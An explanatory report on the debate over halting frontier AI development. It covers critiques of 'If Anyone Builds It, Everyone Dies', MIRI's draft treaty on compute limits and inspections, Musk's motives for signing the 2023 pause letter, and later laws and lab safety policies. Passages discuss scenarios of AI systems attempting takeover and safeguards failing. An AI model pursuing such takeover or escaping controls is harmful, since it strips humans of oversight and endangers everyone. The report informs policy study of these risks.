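Reviews of the book varied widely. The Guardian made it book of the day, while Stephen Marche compared it in the New York Times to a Scientology manual. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, found the situation worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". In *Book Review*, Transformer's reviewer wanted it to be a wake-up call but regretted that it was "such a chore to read". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book lacked the evidence its title would lead one to expect. They build AI and so have a stake in the answer, but Adam Becker, who has none,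 also complained in The Atlantic that the authors had no evidence-based scientific case.

Collier's review is more interesting because she too worries about superintelligence. She argued that the book depends on a sudden jump in capability, which its authors hardly defend. If AI improves gradually, she argued, people can learn from each system before they face the next, and they get more than one try. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusions by 2008, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and that he had kept the same argument even though the technology had since changed completely.

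Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a fast jump in AI capability. A longer reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, argued that failed takeovers by weaker systems might teach people something, but would give them no experience of an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier withdrew some of her wording about an intelligence explosion but kept her main objection. She wrote that taking over the world is hard and may require slow laboratory experiments that no amount of intelligence can replace. She would have agreed with a book arguing that there was "an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

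She seems right on this point. The Portuguese example is good evidence that safeguards can fail in ways their designers did not foresee, but it cannot show that every safeguard must fail. A policy of halting may be justified without so strong a claim, and MIRI tried to avoid relying on it in the agreement it published two months later.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They would limit training to 10^24 operations for new models and 10^23 for further training of existing ones. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 limit and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall published weights, but inspectors could stop anyone with a large cluster from improving those models much.

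As the first step in verification, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, register it and move it to a declared site. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours.

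A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Under the treaty, countries could also demand inspections at short notice and continue spying on each other.

The hardware limit supports the training limit. An H100 performs at most 989 × 10^12 operations a second, so the largest cluster that could escape monitoring would need

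10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

or about two years at full speed, to reach the ceiling. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, and the same 16 chips could train it in three days. Yudkowsky's answer in 2023 was a falling ceiling. The agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds too, but eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want. They propose to restrict the research instead. They call this "normally a bad idea", and expect it to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people.

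MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still allows airstrikes, but with conditions. Countries with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could use sanctions and asset freezes and, as a last resort, "targeted cyber or military action". They would have to explain their actions publicly, limit the damage to others, and stop once the project stopped. Any unauthorised development beyond the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for.

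Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would create surveillance powers that governments could abuse. They answer the concern about abuse by arguing that the present course could leave one company, and perhaps fewer than ten people, in control of a superintelligence. They also admit that no government is ready to sign, so they propose starting with small steps, such as a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and moving to binding limits only later.

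In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online treaty that accompanies their book, Yudkowsky and Soares advise governments against measures that only preserve the option of stopping later, because they think the situation is already out of control. In 2026, the pacing letter called for such an option.

### Worried, but against a shutdown

MIRI found allies among the campaign groups that formed after 2023, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the book the most important of the decade. Collier, however, describes MIRI as increasingly isolated within AI safety research. The book proposes making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, half the number allowed in the later agreement. She writes that mainstream safety organisations see this as giving up valuable work for policies that nobody can implement and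 that would wreck the world economy if anyone did.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, puts the risk from AI between 1% and 10% and considers it enormously important, but he opposed the book's demand for a global ban. He wrote that a ban was extremely unlikely to happen, and that if governments did it badly, the leaders would stop while the laggards caught up, leaving more competitors when the race resumed. Scher and colleagues largely share this concern about a partial halt. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so they want a worldwide one. MIRI argues that the coalition would not need every country, because it could control access to advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud computing.

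In *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI understood MacAskill to be content with letting the race continue. MacAskill said this was wrong. He favours monitoring computing power, slowing the period in which AI systems automate AI research, and taking many other technical and political measures that each help a little. He also leans towards thinking that somewhat faster development now would be mildly good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner. Bensinger accepted that he had probably misread MacAskill, and thought the two sides agreed on most of what mattered for policy.

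Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who shares much of MacAskill's view, told Bensinger that MIRI was to blame for some of the confusion. He said the book had focused on the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, when much weaker claims would have supported government action.

They disagree about whether anything short of a halt would work. MacAskill said he knew nobody who put the risk at 10% and also believed that only a global moratorium could reduce it. He expects AI systems a little below superintelligence to help with alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that such systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to rely on. Without that doubt, their 10% argument would support major action on AI, but not necessarily a halt.

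Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* why Yudkowsky and Soares will not ask for less than a full shutdown. He observes that a compromise is worth making only if the smaller measure greatly improves the odds of survival, and they believe that politically easy measures barely change those odds.

Calling for a full shutdown may put off potential supporters of AI safety. MacAskill recalled trying to persuade someone rich enough to double all philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, and the idea annoyed them. MacAskill guessed that the TIME essay was largely responsible. But in March 2023, a member of the effective altruism forum sent the essay to four friends outside the movement. One found it overwrought but still wanted safeguards. Another could not see why an AI would kill everyone, but thought developers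 should slow down drastically if experts took the possibility seriously.

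## Did signatories of the pause letter want to slow their rivals?

Elon Musk was the best-known signatory of the pause letter, and within three weeks of its publication reporters found that he had just founded an AI company. Critics suspected that he, and perhaps other signatories, wanted a pause so they could catch up with the leading labs. OpenAI (2025) made this charge in response to Musk's lawsuit accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. The company alleged that he had "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 and days later "noisily supported" a moratorium whose effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up".

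OpenAI was Musk's opponent in court and the company with the most to lose from a pause, so its account needs checking against other records.

### xAI, from incorporation to merger

SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business register, confirms that X.AI Corp. filed its articles of incorporation as a for-profit company on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and 13 days before the date on the letter. Musk was the sole director and his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, was the secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*.

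In April, Silicon Republic cited a Business Insider report that Musk had recently bought 10,000 graphics processors for one of Twitter's data centres. IndustryWeek reported that he had hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter. Neither outlet said when he bought the processors, so he may or may not have had them when he signed the letter. OpenAI alleges that in the months before xAI's public launch he was also recruiting researchers by promising them a rival to OpenAI.

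The Wall Street Journal had found the Nevada filing for xAI by mid-April, three months before Musk announced the company on 12 July. He said then that its purpose was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'*). *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, one listener's notes on the launch event, records him saying that he was building xAI as competition to OpenAI.

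xAI released its chatbot, Grok, in beta on 4 November 2023. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI* quotes the company's description of it as "the best we could do with 2 months of training". By xAI's own tests it was still weaker than GPT-4. Grok 2 followed in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 that July. To train its models, xAI built a computing cluster called Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in three months.

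In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, and valued itself at $80 billion. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 at a reported value of about $250 billion, according to a report from Encode, an AI advocacy group. OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion. Two months after the acquisition, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt xAI's Grok for technical work because rival tools were better.

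### Musk's explanations

When OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk under oath about the letter, he said he had signed it because "it seemed like a good idea", not because he had just incorporated a competitor. "I signed it, as many people did, to urge caution with AI development," he said, as quoted in *Musk bashes OpenAI in deposition*.

At the trial in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed the letter. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories. The Nevada record shows that xAI was incorporated before Musk signed, although *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, the live coverage that reports this exchange, gives the opposite order.

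Neither answer deals with the conflict of interest. Other people also signed, but few of them were starting a competitor to the company they were asking to stop, so their signatures don't justify Musk's silence about xAI.

The trial did not settle Musk's motives either. Stuart Russell, who had advised on the letter, appeared as an expert witness for Musk. Before he did, the judge ruled that he could not discuss extinction, because the case concerned a charitable trust and not AI safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, when Musk's lawyer insisted that the risk was real, the judge replied that it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology". The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

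### Would a pause have let him catch up?

The letter's terms suited a newcomer, because a company with no model could have caught up to GPT-4 while OpenAI waited.

Whether six months would have been enough depends on the chips. OpenAI's court filing says that GPT-4 took 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, which comes to about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and is close to the outside estimate that FLI relied on in 2023. Suppose that Musk's 10,000 processors were Nvidia A100s, the standard chip of the time, with a peak of 312 × 10^12 operations a second, and that his engineers achieved 40% of that. A run on the scale of GPT-4 would have taken

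2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 0.4 × 312 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^7 seconds

or about 195 days, slightly longer than the pause. With the newer H100s it would have taken about two months. So he could perhaps have matched the scale of GPT-4 by the end of September, but only with the fast chips or with everything ready on the first day. In fact xAI needed until November to produce a weaker model. In Musk's case, then, FLI was right that six months was too short to catch up.

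A pause would also have hindered OpenAI less than its lawyers later implied. If the company had not started training GPT-5, as Altman said that April, the moratorium would at first have stopped very little of its work.

Musk did not write the letter's terms either, and OpenAI does not allege in its account of the episode that he influenced the text. His foundation's donations to FLI are a reason to ask whether he had influence, but they are not evidence that he did.

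### Did Musk have a competitive motive?

Musk kept his own project quiet and went on preparing it, as someone who wanted a pause in order to catch up would. But the letter allowed him to buy chips and hire people, so he didn't break its terms by doing so.

Elon Musk was worried about AI before he had an AI company to protect, so a competitive motive alone does not explain his concern. He compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and paid for FLI's first research grants in 2015, eight years before xAI existed.

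Musk's long record helps him less than it appears to, because for most of that time he was also trying to lead the field. According to OpenAI's filing, he demanded sole control of a planned for-profit arm in 2017, and Ilya Sutskever warned him by email against creating an "AGI dictatorship", meaning one person's control over AI that outperforms humans. Musk then proposed that his car company, Tesla, absorb OpenAI. OpenAI, his opponent, chose these quotations, but they suggest that he feared advanced AI mainly in other people's hands. Although his own company, xAI, also sought a profit, he said at the trial that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought one, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

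A better test of Musk's motives would be whether he called for restraint while xAI was ahead, but it has mostly been behind. It was still behind when he backed a slowdown again in September 2026. FLI's list of prominent supporters of the 2025 superintelligence statement did not include him, though the list was not complete.

Musk would probably have signed the letter even if he had not founded xAI, since it asked for something close to what he had been saying for years. But xAI gave him a second reason to sign, and he should have disclosed it. Someone can also consistently want everyone to stop and still build as fast as possible if others won't, but outsiders can't distinguish that position from wanting only one's rivals to stop.

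### Mostaque, Leahy and the lab employees

Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, was one of two other AI company heads named in the first reports. His company had no language model near GPT-4, so the pause would have held up much larger companies without affecting his business. It is therefore reasonable in principle to suspect that he wanted to slow his rivals. But he publicly expressed doubts about a six-month pause, which would be odd for someone hoping to profit from one. He also signed the superintelligence statement in 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. A ban on superintelligence would give a smaller company less opportunity to catch up, because it would stop everyone at the same point and has no end date.

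Connor Leahy was chief executive of Conjecture, which Kahn called "another A.I. lab". It was a small London company that worked mainly on AI safety. Leahy could have gained customers or attention from public alarm about AI, but Conjecture could not have overtaken OpenAI in six months.

The charge is harder to make against the DeepMind researchers who signed. Google, which owns DeepMind, was trying to catch up with OpenAI in March 2023, and the pause would have left it free to train a model as strong as GPT-4. But Google also had the money and chips to go well beyond GPT-4, so these researchers were asking their own employer to accept a limit. They signed as individuals, and one of them, Krakovna, was a co-founder of FLI. Nobody from OpenAI had signed in the first days, which is consistent with a wish to slow rivals, but also with the simpler explanation that it is awkward to sign a letter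 aimed at one's own company.

Most of the prominent signatories did not run companies that built AI models. Kahn's report and Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* name ten signatories between them, including the Pinterest co-founder Evan Sharp and Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple. Of the ten, only Musk, Mostaque and Leahy ran such companies. This sample is small, and reporters chose the names because they were well known. FLI's count of over 1,800 chief executives doesn't help much, because it doesn't separate those whose companies built AI from the others.

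Russell's stated reason was that governments move slowly and needed a pause so that "regulation can catch up", as quoted by Sharma (2025). Struckman and Kupiec's 2023 interviews also count against a general plan to slow rivals. Almost none of the signatories they spoke to expected a pause, so few of them could have been planning to use one to catch up. Struckman and Kupiec did not quote Musk, so the interviews are weak evidence about his motives.

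### Does the motive affect the argument?

Musk's reasons for signing the letter, even if selfish, don't affect whether its claims about propaganda, jobs and loss of control are true. Readers can check those claims without knowing anything about xAI.

But FLI also relied on the signatories' reputations. It put famous names at the top of the list and cited the number of chief executives and professors, which invited readers to take the signatures as expert testimony. Readers can reasonably give less weight to signatories with something to gain. Without Musk's signature, the letter would have lost some publicity but very little expertise, since Bengio and Russell are much better judges of the technology.

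Self-interest is also a reason to discount the arguments of the letter's opponents. OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake if it had to stop. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* observed in 2026 that nearly all of OpenAI's founders had warned of the dangers of AI while trying to build it as fast as possible, and that each side at the trial wanted the court to believe only the statements by these people that helped its case. Disqualifying everyone with a self-interest would exclude almost everyone who had built a frontier model.

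A competitive motive is still a good reason to read the proposal's terms more closely. A limit set at the level of the leader's latest product restrains the leader first, whoever proposes it. FLI could have avoided this effect by asking every lab to stop at its own current level, but that would have protected OpenAI's lead.

Arvind Narayanan suspected nearly the opposite of what OpenAI later alleged, writing on Twitter that the letter would probably "benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate". When the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown in 2026, critics similarly accused them of regulatory capture. A pause can favour laggards by letting them catch up, or leaders by keeping newcomers out, depending on where the limit is and who has to obey it. Accusing supporters of self-interest does not show which effect a given proposal would have.

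### Could anyone rely on a signature?

Musk was correct that the letter was non-binding. The Future of Life Institute asked "all AI labs" to pause, but the text did not oblige signatories to do anything. A signatory who then trained a large model would have been inconsistent, but would not have broken a promise.

That defence has a drawback, because the labs' main difficulty was that they did not trust one another to stop. A RAND report of December 2025, described in eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case*, modelled the race to build human-level AI as a prisoner's dilemma: each lab would rather that all stopped than that all raced, but racing is the better choice for each lab whatever the others do. RAND found that the incentives continue to favour acceleration until the competitors can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. Axios'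 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison three years after the letter.

Signing is as easy for someone who means to race as for someone who means to stop, so a signature can't assure rivals that the signatory will stop. Musk's signature gave OpenAI no reason to think he would hold back, and once OpenAI learned of xAI, it had a reason to think he wouldn't. He could have made his signature more credible by announcing xAI at the same time, promising to keep it below the limit for as long as the others did, and letting outsiders inspect its chips.

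FLI wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, so it had not planned to rely on signatures. But it did not ask the company heads who signed to commit their own companies to pausing first.

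## What did governments and companies do after the 2023 letter?

No leading lab paused. During the six months of the proposed pause, Google released PaLM 2, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2 with weights that anyone could download. All three were weaker than GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed them. But in May 2023 Google also announced that it was training Gemini, which it meant to compete with GPT-4, and it launched Gemini that December.

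Altman testified in May that OpenAI still had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months. But the company kept improving GPT-4 and released a stronger, cheaper version in November.

Six months after the letter, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) observed that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. In *The Pause Letter*, FLI's one-year review, Aguirre (2024) agreed that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He thought governments had done better, and welcomed new measures in the United States, Britain and the EU. But he called the most powerful systems "still largely ungoverned" and complained that companies faced almost no liability when people used their AI to cause harm.

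Max Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies, which he saw as locked in a "race to the bottom". Many signatories had not expected a pause either, so it is fairer to judge the letter by whether it changed what governments did.

### How to tell whether the letter had an effect

Governments had other reasons to act in 2023. ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter and GPT-4 about a week before it, so a law passed afterwards may owe nothing to FLI. Evidence of the letter's influence can be graded from strongest to weakest:

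1. The measure, or the document announcing it, cites the letter.
2. The officials responsible say that the letter moved them.
3. The measure does what the letter asked for.
4. Only the timing fits.

Officials can cite a letter in order to reject it, so a citation alone doesn't show that they followed it. Similar content is weak evidence of influence if someone else had already proposed the same thing. A letter can also change the public mood without leaving a trace in official documents, so checking them for citations and similar content may miss some of its influence.

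### A full example: the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the letter. The draft regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, and general-purpose models fit this scheme poorly. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the EU's governments first left such models out and then brought them in. By 6 December 2022, they had agreed to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, with details to follow, according to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). A developer could have escaped these rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. The EU was therefore already considering rules for general-purpose AI when FLI published its letter, but the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position.

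The Act does not cite the letter, but in April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the Act, from five political groups, published a reply to it. They shared some of FLI's concerns and disagreed with its "more alarmist statements", but endorsed its "core message", by which they meant that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". This fell well short of supporting a pause. They promised to add rules for foundation models, the large general models on which companies build products.

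The members acknowledged FLI's letter but attributed their response mainly to the technology. They wrote that rapid progress in AI and the public's access to it had "prompted us to pause and reflect on our work", and mentioned the letter only after that. Agence Europe reported that they postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April because of new systems such as ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, likewise write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators and started the debate about special rules.

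The Act matches part of what FLI wanted. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to require developers of foundation models to reduce foreseeable risks, with the involvement of independent experts. The compute threshold was added later, during the final negotiations with governments. In October, Google (2023) lobbied against such thresholds, calling them unsuitable, and wanted the rules for general-purpose AI to apply only to high-risk applications. The negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 operations and agreed on 10^25 in December, after a 36-hour session.

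FLI had suggested a compute threshold in March 2023, but the one in the EU AI Act may have come from elsewhere. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the idea to a centre for AI governance, and also points to a July 2023 paper on frontier AI regulation that suggested 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). The Act also uses its threshold differently from how FLI intended. Developers may train models of any size, but above 10^25 FLOP they must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. If the estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 are right, the Act covers GPT-4, which the letter's proposed pause would not have. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) thought the threshold was too high, because the only models he knew of above it were GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others.

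FLI also lobbied on the Act by conventional means. Gstrein and colleagues cite a position paper in which FLI asked legislators to treat foundation models and generative AI as kinds of general-purpose AI. The final Act has a single category of general-purpose AI, as FLI wanted, but this is not evidence that the pause letter influenced the Act, because the letter did not discuss legal definitions.

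ChatGPT's release explains the timing at least as well as the letter does. The letter most likely gave the European Parliament's negotiators one more reason to write rules they were already considering. It probably had little to do with the 10^25 threshold.

The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The law still had the original threshold on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would soon exceed it. By then, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

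### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023, at the first of a series of Senate hearings on AI, the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked three witnesses whether the letter's signatories were right. None of them supported the six-month pause as written, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Gary Marcus, who had signed, said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to hold back deployment instead, so that no company could release a system to 100 million people without outside review. Altman told Hawley that "the frame of the letter is wrong". He wanted models to pass audits and safety standards before training, and asked whether labs should "pause for another six" months when the first six ended. IBM's Christina Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

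The senators were no keener on a pause. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that "the world won't wait" and that the United States had adversaries who were moving ahead. Cory Booker pointed out that nobody had the power to enforce a pause. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic and said he had signed the letter to draw attention to the problems. The letter came up by name, which suggests that senators had heard of it, but the hearing is weaker evidence that it had persuaded them.

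FLI's call for a regulator gained more support. Lindsey Graham and Peter Welch both wanted an agency to license AI systems, and Altman supported the idea. He suggested that the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence was a compute threshold, which regulators could lower as algorithms improved. He preferred to test for capabilities, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. But he said OpenAI had already been calling for licences, so little of this can be credited to the letter. Congress did not create the agency.

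### The White House commitments and executive order

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to have outside experts help test their systems before release, protect unreleased model weights, and develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated content. FLI had also asked for audits and watermarks.

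The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which sets out the companies' commitments, limits the commitments about particular models to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. FLI had wanted the labs to stop at almost exactly this point. But the companies promised only to test such models, and they also committed to developing and deploying advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

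The announcement describes the administration's own meetings with company heads, researchers and civil rights leaders, and does not mention the letter. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, linked the commitments' focus on models beyond the frontier to the July paper on frontier AI regulation, which two CNAS staff had helped write. It also noted that the commitments would not apply to new models that only matched GPT-4. That threshold closely resembles FLI's, but the July paper is a more direct explanation for it.

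Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further, requiring companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls this the first working example of a compute threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) predicted that a company crossing either the American or the European threshold would spend "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

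The order also covered hardware. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report it. At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would take

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days, to train a model at the reporting threshold. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models. FLI had asked for both kinds of tracking, which makes the order the closest match to its requests among the measures of 2023. But the figure of 10^26 had appeared in the July paper, and it was about five times the estimate for GPT-4. A company that crossed it had to send the government information, not wait for permission to continue.

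### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In June 2023 the British government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the letter, to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. In April he had written an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI". The government had planned the taskforce partly to build up Britain's own AI capability, but under Hogarth it concentrated on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

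His appointment shows that ministers did not mind his views and perhaps shared some of them, but not that the letter changed their minds. He was already a prominent investor in AI companies, and the essay set out his views at much greater length.

The twelve European legislators had asked the Commission's president and Biden to hold a world summit on AI. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held one at Bletchley Park that November, though their request is not known to have prompted it. The Future of Life Institute sent recommendations in advance, and Tegmark asked in one of its press releases that there be no "second-tier" participants. China attended and was one of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

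The Bletchley Declaration warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised cooperation, but it put no limit on training. Several governments and companies also agreed to voluntary government testing of new models before release. FLI had asked for outside testing, but the evidence that the pause letter influenced the summit is mostly the summit's timing. It is easier to show that supporters of the letter now had official roles from which they could influence later policy. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised on the letter, was chosen to lead an international scientific report on AI safety.

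### The extinction statement and the companies' promises

The heads of the leading labs were willing to say that AI was dangerous, but not to pause. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023 on the risk of extinction from AI, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Other signatories included Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google.

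The statement helped people who wanted a pause, even though a lab's chief executive could sign it and continue training models. Critics had called the fear of extinction hype, and campaigners could now answer that the people building the technology said they shared it. Some critics instead concluded that the companies liked the publicity.

The labs then wrote their own rules for when to stop development. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, three days before the six-month pause the letter called for would have ended. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic would test its models for these capabilities during training. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release until they were.

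OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from "low" to "critical" on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI said it would release a model only if it rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model that still rated "critical" with them. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Musk's xAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

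These policies resemble what Altman had told the Senate he wanted instead of a "calendar-clock pause". Under them, work resumes when the safeguards are ready, which addresses his question about what happens after six months. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Aguirre objected that even careful companies planned to experiment until their models became "manifestly dangerous" and only then consider pausing, which he thought would be too late.

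The first serious test of Anthropic's policy came in May 2025, when the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the level of concern for biological weapons. It turned on stricter safeguards, as the policy required, and released the model. This suggests that a company with safeguards ready can cross a threshold without stopping for long.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since weakened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. It also removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, although manipulating people's beliefs was the first danger Altman had suggested to the Senate as a licensing threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that stopping while less careful competitors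 continued would not make the world safer. It now says it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Both companies' policies now include exceptions for competition, which FLI had said in 2023 kept the labs from stopping alone.

### Reversals in 2024 and 2025

The American bill closest to FLI's requests failed. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly independent audits, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Musk supported it even though it would have applied to his own company, xAI, so his support is somewhat better evidence of sincere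 concern than his signature on a non-binding letter.

California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Critics of compute thresholds had been making the first argument since 2023. The second is close to the reasoning behind the EU's original approach, which EU legislators had found inadequate for general-purpose models.

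Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, ending the 10^26 reporting threshold after less than 15 months. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule.

The next month France hosted the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text didn't sufficiently address national security or provide enough practical clarity on global governance. Days later the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of Hogarth's taskforce, the AI Security Institute, and said the institute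 would concentrate on crime and national security.

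## How did groups campaigning for a pause arise, and what have they done?

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma put his job as head of a company on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. He had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The letter inspired the group's name, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

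PauseAI began as a chat server for volunteers. By mid-2026 it reported national groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 volunteer applications a month, on a total budget of less than $600,000 over three years. Around the end of 2025 a small paid staff took over from a leadership team of about twenty people. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had previously worked in deep learning for a decade. In the summer of 2026 he warned that the group would run out of money in October, but it was still organising marches in November.

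PauseAI US is a separate organisation. Its founder, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on animal welfare. Two people who had been involved in PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law in peaceful protests. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the pair founded Stop AI, which demands a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a London nonprofit that lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence and has published a policy plan called "A Narrow Path". Connor Leahy, one of the AI company heads who signed the pause letter, has been its US director since March 2026. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written and not very reliable reference site, lists no major funders for ControlAI.

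### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI wants a treaty but has changed its mind about how to get one. In October 2024, it hoped that a summit would produce a text for every UN member state to sign (PauseAI, 2024). Four months later, it observed that three AI summits had produced nothing binding (PauseAI, 2025). It now wanted a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It also wanted all countries to take part, but did not explain what would happen if one refused.

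The treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. A developer would need the agency's approval before training any model above a certain size, and again before releasing it. PauseAI suggests one billion parameters as the size, which is very small. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^9 × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^22 operations

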